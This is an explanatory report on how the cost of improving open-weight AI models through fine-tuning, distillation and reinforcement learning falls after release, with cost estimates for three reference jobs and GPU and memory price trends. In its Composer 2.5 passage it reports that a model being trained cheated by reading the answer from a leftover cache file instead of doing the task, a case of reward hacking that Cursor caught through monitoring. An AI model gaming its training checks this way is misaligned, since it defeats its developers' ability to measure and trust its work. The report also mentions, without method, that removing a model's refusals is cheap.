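# How the cost of improving an open-weight AI model falls in the years after its release

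## What is being projected, and why does the cost change after release?

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and train further. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on their developers' servers, and customers pay to send them requests. People who download an open-weight model often improve it for their own purposes, such as handling a minority language or drafting legal documents. The cost depends a good deal on when they do this, because the released weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper, training methods get more efficient, and stronger models appear that can supply training examples. An improvement that only a well-funded company can afford in the month of release may be affordable for a small team, or one person,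 a few years later.

How far the cost falls in the first three to five years matters most for the developer's decision to release the model's weights. The developer tests the model before release against what people could do with it at current prices, and cannot withdraw it when prices change.

### What people do to a released model

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, consists of layers of small processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other material through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands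 of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result for particular uses, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its developer's spending for free.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, with far less data than the first training used. It takes several forms, and their main expenses differ. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of good answers and adjusts the model's weights towards them, so the expense lies mostly in getting good examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards successes and penalises failures. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, nobody has to write out answers, but the model has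 to produce a great many attempts, each of which uses computing power. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a set of questions and the student model trains on the answers, so nobody has to write the examples by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models.

A small change to a model takes little computing. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers set out to correct systematic errors in a model's forecasts. They downloaded Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. They attached a small set of extra weights (an adapter, by a method called LoRA) and trained only the adapter, moving each forecast closer to the rational answer. They used standard open-source software and describe the computing cost as negligible next to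 the millions of dollars it takes to pre-train a frontier model. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that fine-tuning the largest open models still requires substantial computing and expertise, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

All of this concerns adding ability to a model, not removing its trained refusals. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) already judged removing refusals to be extremely cheap, but they were much less sure how easily anyone could add a capability that a model lacks.

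Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the weights for download. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain.

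### The bill and its three parts

The quantity to project is the cost of bringing one given model to one stated level of capability at a stated date after its release. Suppose an open-weight model solves 40% of the problems in some programming test when it comes out. What would it cost to get this same model to 60%, for somebody who starts on release day, and for somebody who starts three years later? The model and the target stay put and only the date moves. (For some pairs of model and target no amount of money may suffice, because the model is simply too small, and then the question has no answer in dollars.)

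This is narrower than the usual subject of published cost trends, which is the cost of training a model from scratch to a given level of performance. In a typical case from Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of a decline like that can come from better network designs and better pre-training, neither of which much helps someone who starts from existing weights.

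For a released model the bill has three parts:

$$C(t) = N(t)\,c(t) + M(t)\,q(t) + H(t)$$

Here $t$ is the time since release, $N$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training needs, and $c$ is the price of one operation. $M$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, that the trainer buys from a teacher model, and $q$ is the price of one token. $H$ is the remaining cost, which covers staff, the data they collect and check, and failed trials. The formula only itemizes the cost, which could be divided in other ways. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), an economics paper on firms that adapt other companies' models, also separates the cost of preparing data from the cost of computing.

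Cheaper computing lowers $c$, and better training methods lower $N$, but only if they work on weights that somebody else has already trained. This part of algorithmic progress is the fixed-weights gain. Chan and colleagues list several candidates, including LoRA, which cut the number of weights to train on GPT-3 by four orders of magnitude with no apparent loss of performance, and a combination of LoRA with quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits), which cut the memory requirement 15-fold. The saving is mostly in memory, so the trainer needs fewer or less expensive machines. Training one weight in ten thousand does not make training ten thousand times cheaper, because every step still passes the data through the whole network. Both methods are now standard, so the starting cost of any model released today already reflects them, and counting them as a future decline would count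 them twice.

Cheaper teachers lower $q$. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found that the lowest price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Better teachers may reduce $M$, if a few good examples can replace many mediocre ones. Time also helps because distillation needs a teacher stronger than the student. For a model near the frontier at release, there may be few such teachers, or none whose owner will sell its outputs for distillation. Three years later there should be plenty. In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether a student learned a teacher's ability or only its style, and Chan and colleagues cite work on both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits distillation with greatly increasing the efficiency of fine-tuning for some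 models.

$H$ follows none of these trends closely. The failed runs it includes get cheaper along with computing, and model-generated examples have begun to replace some of the hand labour. But somebody still has to decide what to train on, write the tests and notice when a run has gone wrong, and wages don't fall with chip prices. Even a modest $H$ therefore limits how far the total cost can fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that $H$ is a tenth of the cost at release and stays constant, while everything else falls to a third of its previous cost each year. After three years everything else is 27 times cheaper, but the total has fallen only about 7.5-fold, and it can never fall more than tenfold.

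A trainer can also partly substitute one part for another, for example by buying more teacher output and running less RL or paying fewer people to write examples. The cheapest mix in year four may therefore be quite different from the cheapest mix at release, so a projection that holds the mix constant would be somewhat too high.

### Who can pay as the cost falls

Pilz and colleagues work with a simpler bill, one that has only computing in it, and ask what happens to different actors as it shrinks. An actor invests $i$ dollars. Hardware price-performance, a function $f_h$, turns the dollars into a budget of $b$ operations. Algorithmic efficiency, a function $f_a$, turns the operations into performance $p$, meaning something directly measurable such as accuracy on test data:

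$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance each year. The access effect is the resulting fall in the investment needed to reach a given performance, and the performance effect is the rise in the performance a given investment achieves. The paper takes these names from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which described the two effects for data instead of computing. The falling cost of improving a released model is an example of the access effect. One picks a target $p^*$ and finds the smallest $i$ that reaches it in year $t$, except that the starting point is now a trained model and $f_a$ includes only the fixed-weights gain.

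Their illustration has three actors: a large investor who pushes the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small academic group. A model acquires some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At $t=0$ nobody can afford to train such a model. Efficiency improvements make it affordable for the large investor by $t=1$, the secondary actor by $t=2$, and the individual by $t=3$, when the other two are well past X. The curves are conceptual, so they show the order in which the actors reach X but not the dates.

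The illustration assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and they increasingly keep new methods to themselves. Both trends widen the leaders' advantage. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it, because everyone else catches up once the leaders can improve no further. Recognition of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

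An open release breaks the last assumption. The individual no longer has to wait until $t=3$ for Capability X, because the large investor has released a model that has it. The individual only has to pay to improve that model to the level they want, and $C(t)$ is the cost of doing so. The leaders are still ahead, but whether their lead protects anybody depends on the field. A stronger model may find software flaws before weaker ones can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

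Chan and colleagues start from models that are already public, and distinguish reducing the cost of fine-tuning from sharing it. Sharing doesn't lower $C(t)$ and may raise it, but each participant pays less. In one experiment they cite, training across machines on a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Groups can also train separate models on a common base and merge them, for example one that knows a language and one that knows a task. The simplest form of sharing is for one team to pay the full cost and publish the result. Tse and colleagues raise this possibility for models with their safeguards removed, which ordinary users can then download, and it applies to any other improvement. So the first date that matters is when some team willing to publish the result can afford the work, which may be long before the average user can.

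Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning raises hazard (the severity and prevalence of sources of harm). It doesn't change what small groups that already want to carry out attacks hope to gain, but it lowers their costs by giving them a model that can coach them. Defenders get cheaper fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues think it helps defenders less, because states mostly fail to trace attacks for lack of sensors in the right places, not for lack of processing power, and fail to punish them because of jurisdiction. A separate worry is that cost sharing would create many more models that need expensive safety testing, some of them from anonymous groups that nobody can force to do it. The argument is qualitative, with no estimate of how much hazard would rise, and it applies only where the cost of computing is what holds an attacker back.

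One objection is that fine-tuning makes little difference because algorithmic progress will soon make training from scratch cheap anyway. They answer that if a model cost $100 million to train and that cost halved every nine months, the rate other researchers had measured in image recognition, it would still take about 12 years to reach $1,000. That rate covers only the fall in the number of operations. Adding the hardware trend that Pilz and colleagues cite, a doubling of price-performance roughly every two years, shortens the wait to about nine years, which is still long. The calculation answers the objection about training from scratch, but it doesn't address the option of waiting and downloading a newer open model that already has the ability.

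Chan and colleagues weigh the benefits of cheaper fine-tuning against the hazards. Academic labs need affordable fine-tuning to study models. The discovery that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A" relied on it. Volunteer groups can adapt models to languages that no large company would support, and wide access keeps the most capable systems from serving only governments and large corporations. Chan and colleagues name the availability of training data as a major uncertainty in whether costs will fall for the most worrying uses. Code for fine-tuning is easy to find, but how much data is available depends heavily on the domain. The cost of obtaining data is part of $H$, which cheaper chips do little to reduce.

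## What does it cost to improve an open model today?

Improving an open-weight model today can cost anywhere from under $2,000 to tens of millions of dollars. The cost depends on the size of the model, and even more on whether the trainer can copy a stronger model or has to rely on reinforcement learning. Three reference jobs, labelled A, B and C, cover that range, and the later projections start from their costs.

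Nearly all of the computing happens on GPUs, specialised chips that trainers usually rent by the hour. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The calculations here use $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) assume for Nvidia's H100 chip in *SERA*. Denain and Wu (2026) use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Small customers can pay much more. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, gives a price of $36 an hour for a cloud machine with eight H100s, or $4.50 per chip.

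### Job A: copying a teacher

Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained Qwen3-32B to work as a coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. They trained it on records of a stronger model doing such tasks from start to finish. The usual way to produce these records is to plant a bug in a program that has good tests, ask the stronger model to fix it, and run the tests to check the fix. This takes a lot of engineering to set up.

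Shen and colleagues dropped the tests. They gave the teacher a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, and had it make a change. The teacher then wrote a description of the change and, in a fresh attempt, tried to reproduce it from the description alone. If enough lines of the two versions matched, the example went into the training set. At the scales they tried, examples that matched only partly were as useful as fully verified ones.

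Training costs $0.056 per example, or 0.028 GPU-hours, so 10,000 examples take 280 GPU-hours and cost $560. The price of the teacher's work depends on the teacher:

- GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.AI, costs about $360 for 10,000 examples through Z.AI's paid service.
- The stronger GLM-4.6 costs about $1,140 through the same service.
- Running GLM-4.5-Air on rented GPUs costs about $1,310.

Job A costs between $920 and $1,870 in total. An earlier method that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher would have cost about $5,200 for the same number of examples. Each example takes about 35 requests to the teacher, and each request includes the whole conversation so far. As a result, 96% of the billed tokens are repeated text, charged at a discount, and only 1% are new text from the teacher.

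Shen and colleagues measured a score of 44.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, with 7,400 examples and 46.6% with 16,000. The first few hundred examples are by far the best value, since 400 of them, costing at most $75, gave 33.5%. Costs beyond 16,000 examples are guesswork. The paper puts the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, an open model that scores 50%, at $7,000 in one appendix and $23,000 in another, although both assume the same teacher and prices.

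These figures cover one successful run by someone who already knows the recipe. Shen and colleagues generated more than 200,000 examples over the whole project, and at their rates that much teacher output would cost $7,000 to $26,000.

### Job B: reinforcement learning at a million dollars

The teacher limits Job A's results. Shen and colleagues found that students can exceed their teachers only slightly, and they expect that RL may be the only way to make further progress at the frontier.

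RL costs more than supervised fine-tuning. *Glasseek* (2026) describes using both to train Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, to research questions by searching. Supervised fine-tuning took 16 GPUs for 15 hours, or 240 GPU-hours, which costs $480 at $2 per GPU-hour. The RL that followed took 32 GPUs for 48 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours, which costs about $3,070. For coding agents of about 32 billion weights, Shen and colleagues cite two RL projects that used 4,601 and 9,180 H100-hours, or about $9,200 and $18,400. They calculate that their own method reaches the cheaper project's score for $352.

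For a model of about 100 billion weights, the best-documented case is Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, from the company Prime Intellect. They started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights (here 12 billion) for any one token. The whole project, including supervised fine-tuning, RL and trial runs, occupied 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips for two months. Taking two months as 60 days, or 1,440 hours:

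$$512 \text{ GPUs} \times 1{,}440 \text{ hours} \times \$2 \approx \$1.5 \text{ million}$$

At Denain and Wu's range of prices, this would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million. Job B is assumed to take 500,000 GPU-hours, two-thirds of the INTELLECT-3 total, because somebody following the published recipe could skip many of the trial runs. That would cost $1 million, about the same as OpenAI's budget for testing gpt-oss for misuse.

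The RL stage costs so much because it uses about a thousand times as many attempts as Job A uses examples, and each costs about the same. Each training step gave the model 256 problems and had it attempt each one 16 times. A step took 480 GPUs about 25 minutes, which is 200 GPU-hours or $400. Three-quarters of those GPUs only generated attempts. One attempt therefore cost about 10 cents, roughly the cost of a finished example in Job A, including the teacher. At that price, $1 million buys about ten million attempts, while Job A uses 10,000 examples.

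INTELLECT-3 beat Z.AI's finished version of the same base model on all six tests the team reports. The gains ranged from about one point on graduate-level science questions to eight points on programming problems and on a broad knowledge test. That is a modest return on $1.5 million, but Prime Intellect started from the raw base model and had to redo all of Z.AI's refinement before it could get ahead. Someone who started from the finished model might pay less for the same gain. Scores were still rising when the run ended, so a larger budget would probably have raised them further.

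Senghaas and colleagues paid almost nothing for teacher output because others had already published it. Their supervised stage used about 220 billion tokens, mainly from public collections of answers by DeepSeek's R1. At Z.AI's price of $1.10 per million output tokens for GLM-4.5-Air, that much text would cost about $240,000.

The GPU bill also leaves out the work of collecting problems with checkable answers. INTELLECT-3 used 21,200 maths problems, 8,600 programming problems with up to 15 tests each, and more than 20,000 ready-made copies of software projects for the model to repair. The maths checker rejected a fair number of correct answers, so the team had a second model recheck every answer marked wrong.

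### Job C: a company builds a product on a trillion-weight model

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for any one token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then ran RL on programming tasks inside a copy of its own product.

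The report gives no GPU-hours, but Cursor has disclosed how the compute was split. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said, according to VentureBeat, that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, based on a chart Cursor published, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, with 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and the later training that turned it into K2.5. *Model Drop* (2026) also gives 85%.

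To turn shares into dollars one needs the cost of the base. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, K2.5 continued K2's pre-training for about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which gives $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 15\text{ trillion} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Denain and Wu convert operations into money like this:

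$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

These estimates assume that an H800 chip has a top speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, that training reaches 25% of that speed, and that the chip costs $2 an hour. On those assumptions, the step from K2 to K2.5 took 3.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $6.5 million. The chart gives K2 an equal share, so K2 and the step to K2.5 together cost about $13 million. Cursor's part of Composer 2 cost three times that, about $39 million for 19 million GPU-hours. The same method gives about $73 million for Composer 2.5.

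These are rough numbers. Denain and Wu's ranges for price and for utilisation (15% to 35%) put Cursor's part of Composer 2 anywhere from $21 million to $97 million. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, which extrapolates from other open models, estimates up to $35 million for Kimi K2.5's training, and that would make Cursor's part as much as $105 million. Job C therefore costs about $40 million, give or take a factor of two or more. If Cursor's shares count operations and not GPU-hours, the true cost could be higher still, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. (Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in their main text and only 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the size of this correction is itself unclear.)

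How much the money improved the model depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, they scored 47.3 and 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi, and Cursor itself calls the two similar. Cursor distrusts public tests partly because their answers leak into training data. It points out that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, the test used for Job A, after finding that leading models could produce its solutions from memory. That is a fair reason to build a private test, but a company that trains a model for its own kind of task will see the largest gains when it tests the model on that task.

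Cursor paid for more than GPUs. Its training tasks run in small virtual machines, hundreds of thousands at a time in each cluster, and its engineers wrote their own low-level code for the chips. Cursor also has a product used by working programmers, so it can see what they ask for, which an outside group with the same budget could not. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and had to watch for cheating. In one task, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function, but it found a leftover cache file, worked out the format and read the answer from it. Cursor found such cases with monitoring tools and had to diagnose them, which is skilled work that grows with the amount of RL.

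### Wages and failed runs

None of the three sources gives staff costs, so the table uses assumptions: $25,000 for each month of a skilled engineer's time, with one month for Job A, half the time of INTELLECT-3's 22 named authors over two months for Job B, and 50 people for six months for Job C. The figure for Job C is a guess with no evidence behind it.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
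| Size of model (weights) | 32 billion | 106 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Main method | supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 teacher examples | RL after supervised fine-tuning | continued pre-training, then RL |
| GPU-hours for training | 280 | 500,000 | about 19 million |
| Computing at $2 per GPU-hour | $560 | $1 million | about $40 million |
| Teacher output | $360 to $1,310 | about $240,000, or free if already published | not disclosed |
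| People (assumed) | $25,000 | $550,000 | $7.5 million |

Labor makes up over 90% of the cost of Job A, about a third of Job B and perhaps a sixth of Job C. Job A is therefore close to its minimum cost for a firm that has to pay the engineer, and already cheap for a hobbyist who doesn't count the month's work. Shen and colleagues, a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, chose supervised fine-tuning partly because they didn't have enough people for an RL project. The RL papers on coding agents that they looked at had an average of 12 or more authors.

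Trial runs are the other large cost missing from the table. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax. If Cursor's ratio were similar, the computing behind Job C would cost four to ten times as much as the table shows. The multiple may well be lower, because Cursor didn't need to work out how to pre-train a trillion-weight model and could read what others had published about RL. Denain and Wu looked for this kind of saving among companies that follow the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit the idea and Z.AI's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

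### How the share of the original training cost has changed

A few years ago, researchers could describe fine-tuning as a rounding error on the cost of the original model. The main evidence came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a survey of techniques that people apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Each technique helps on different tests, so the survey converts the improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ on some test, and the same model with the technique scores $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute that would have been needed to reach $p^*$ by pre-training alone. Then

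$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model then beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute of the model's original training. Getting the same improvement from pre-training would have taken additional compute equal to at least 19 times the original amount.

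Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, less than 0.01% would be under $5,000. But fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations cost about 2.5%, and training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text cost about 10%.

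Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the scores from other people's papers. Many of their gains are lower bounds, because the available results showed only that a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. A technique that improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would doesn't necessarily improve other skills by that much. The costs exclude labour. Some techniques need no training but make the model more expensive to use. For example, choosing the best of 100 candidate answers to a maths problem costs about 200 times as much per question. Someone who needs a hard answer only once may still prefer that to paying for training.

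Job A still fits the old rule easily. *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that Qwen3-32B cost about $16 million to train. The $560 of fine-tuning is 0.0035% of that, and including the teacher brings the total to $1,870, or about 0.01%. The two RL projects, at $9,200 and $18,400, come to about 0.1% of the same estimate. For VibeThinker, a small maths and coding model with 1.5 billion weights, the last round of training cost $7,800, or 1.8% of the roughly $435,000 spent on the models it was built on.

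The larger jobs are exceptions to this rule. There is no published estimate of what it cost to train GLM-4.5-Air's base model, which INTELLECT-3 was built on. *AI's Never Just One Thing* puts the cost at $1.5 million to $2 million for open models that use fewer weights per token than this base, and at around $12 million for DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses about three times as many. If the base's cost lies between these figures, Job B costs roughly a tenth to two-thirds as much as the original training. Cursor's own training was about three times as large as the base model's for Composer 2 and nearly six times as large for Composer 2.5.

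The cheap kind of fine-tuning hasn't become more expensive, but a trainer can now spend far more on a released model and keep improving it. RL is one reason. However, Cursor also continued the pre-training and hasn't published how it divided its compute between the two, so RL's share of the change can't be worked out from its figures.

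## How fast does computing get cheaper for buyers and for renters?

Computing makes up most of the cost of Jobs B and C, so how quickly they become affordable depends largely on the price of GPU computing. Up to the end of 2025, that price fell quickly for companies that buy chips and fairly quickly for people who rent them. In 2026, rents rose sharply and memory chips became scarce. The hardware for training at home now costs several times its launch price.

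### What a dollar spent on chips buys

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). At that rate performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI estimated how many units of 24 different chips companies bought in each quarter, and divided the chips' combined speed by their combined price:

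$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, n_i}{\sum_i p_i\, n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold in the quarter, $s_i$ is the chip's peak speed and $p_i$ is its price in 2025 dollars. (Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45%.) Speed means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't increase a chip's measured speed.

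Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) took over from the older H100. Over the whole period it went from $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations per second per dollar, a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years. That is about 40% a year, while Epoch AI's 49% comes from a trend line through all 12 quarters. Both estimates depend heavily on a single change of chip generation.

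The price of any one chip fell slowly. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. Nearly all of the gain in peak speed per dollar came from switching to new chips. By the end of 2025, the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100.

The method limits how well the figure applies to someone improving an open model. It counts the purchase price of the chip but not the server around it, and few small trainers buy their chips. It uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real training never reaches. It prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at roughly what they cost to make, which makes them look too cheap compared with chips that outsiders can buy. The series also stops in December 2025, just before the cost of the other parts of a server jumped.

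An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled more slowly, every 2.46 years, growing about 33% a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, growing about 40% a year. The new estimate is below two years, a doubling time the earlier study described as implausible.

The gap comes partly from what each study measured. The earlier study counted every GPU model once, including gaming cards, and measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, while AI training now mostly uses shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covered Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. It found that performance per dollar grew 31% a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 41% a year in 16-bit.

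Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. New chips cost more at launch than old ones did, so the gains per dollar are smaller still, about 9% a year for memory size and 8% for bandwidth. A job that mostly waits for data from memory therefore gets cheaper more slowly than one limited by the chip's peak speed.

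### Why rents went up

Most people who improve an open model rent their GPUs, and for a while they saved money by waiting. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of the range of contract rents for the H100. The midpoint of that range was about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, $2.00 at the end of 2024 and $1.70 in October 2025. The rent fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year, much faster than the chip's purchase price.

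Then rents started rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 in March 2026, almost 40% above the October low. In April the middle of the range was $2.40, about the same as in mid-2024. SemiAnalysis researches the chip market but also arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but other sources show the same rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in autumn 2026, which show that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

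The owner of a chip has to recover its price over the hours it is rented out. An H100 bought for $26,000 and rented 80% of the time for five years has to earn about $0.74 an hour to cover its own price, and the rent must also cover the rest of the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. But the purchase price is already spent, so when there are more chips than customers, owners will accept almost any rent above the running costs. When customers outnumber chips, the rent can rise far above the cost of providing them.

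Customers pay for the work a chip does, so an old chip that does half the work of a new one should rent for at most half as much. This is why most observers in 2025 expected H100 rents to collapse as Blackwell chips arrived. But that limit holds only if customers can get the new chips. According to SemiAnalysis, demand from coding agents, image and video generation and open models such as Kimi K2.5 used up the spare capacity in January and February 2026, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. AI companies also renewed their contracts on old H100s, so those chips didn't return to the market.

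Supply got worse at the same time. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some rental firms delayed or dropped planned data centres. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report from November 2026, describes server makers demanding 20% to 45% more from buyers at delivery than the contract price. Epoch AI's series ends too early to include any of this.

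Shortages affect small renters most. Large AI companies rent whole clusters for four or five years, and someone who needs a few dozen GPUs for a month gets what is left. Between February and April 2026, SemiAnalysis listed H100s for rent without a contract as sold out. When its staff looked for 64 GPUs of the H100 generation, half the providers they asked had none.

Renting an H100 in late 2026 cost between $2.74 and $3.92 an hour, depending on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price, from mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found median list prices in November of $3.26 for reserved H100s and $3.92 on demand. The $2 assumed for Jobs A, B and C is therefore on the low side now. Job B's 500,000 GPU-hours would cost $1.37 million at the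 transaction price and almost $2 million at Sarı's on-demand price.

At these prices, renters save little by switching to a newer chip. Sarı's median rental price for the B200 is $7.99, just over twice the H100's. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200 is also a little over twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so it is perhaps a tenth cheaper per operation. A company buying chips in late 2025 got about 1.8 times as much speed per dollar from the B200's generation. In a shortage, the owners of new chips keep most of that gain instead of passing it on to renters.

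Rents for the newest chips may have peaked. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports a rent of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in late November, down 7% since the end of October but still well above $4.55 a year earlier. The US government had just restricted exports to Southeast Asia and announced a clampdown on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and Asian data centres were trying to resell their spare capacity to Americans. Indexes differ widely on the level of rents, though. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 in the same week, about 50% higher, and shows the B200 still rising.

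### The memory shortage

DRAM is the working memory in nearly every computer, and AI chips use a fast, stacked form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) explains that HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and they have moved production towards HBM because it pays better.

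According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026), the contract price of one standard DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, though the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4%.

The market research firm TrendForce expects memory to take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). It also expects their total capital spending to grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about a tenth in 2027, so a record budget for data centres need not mean many more GPUs.

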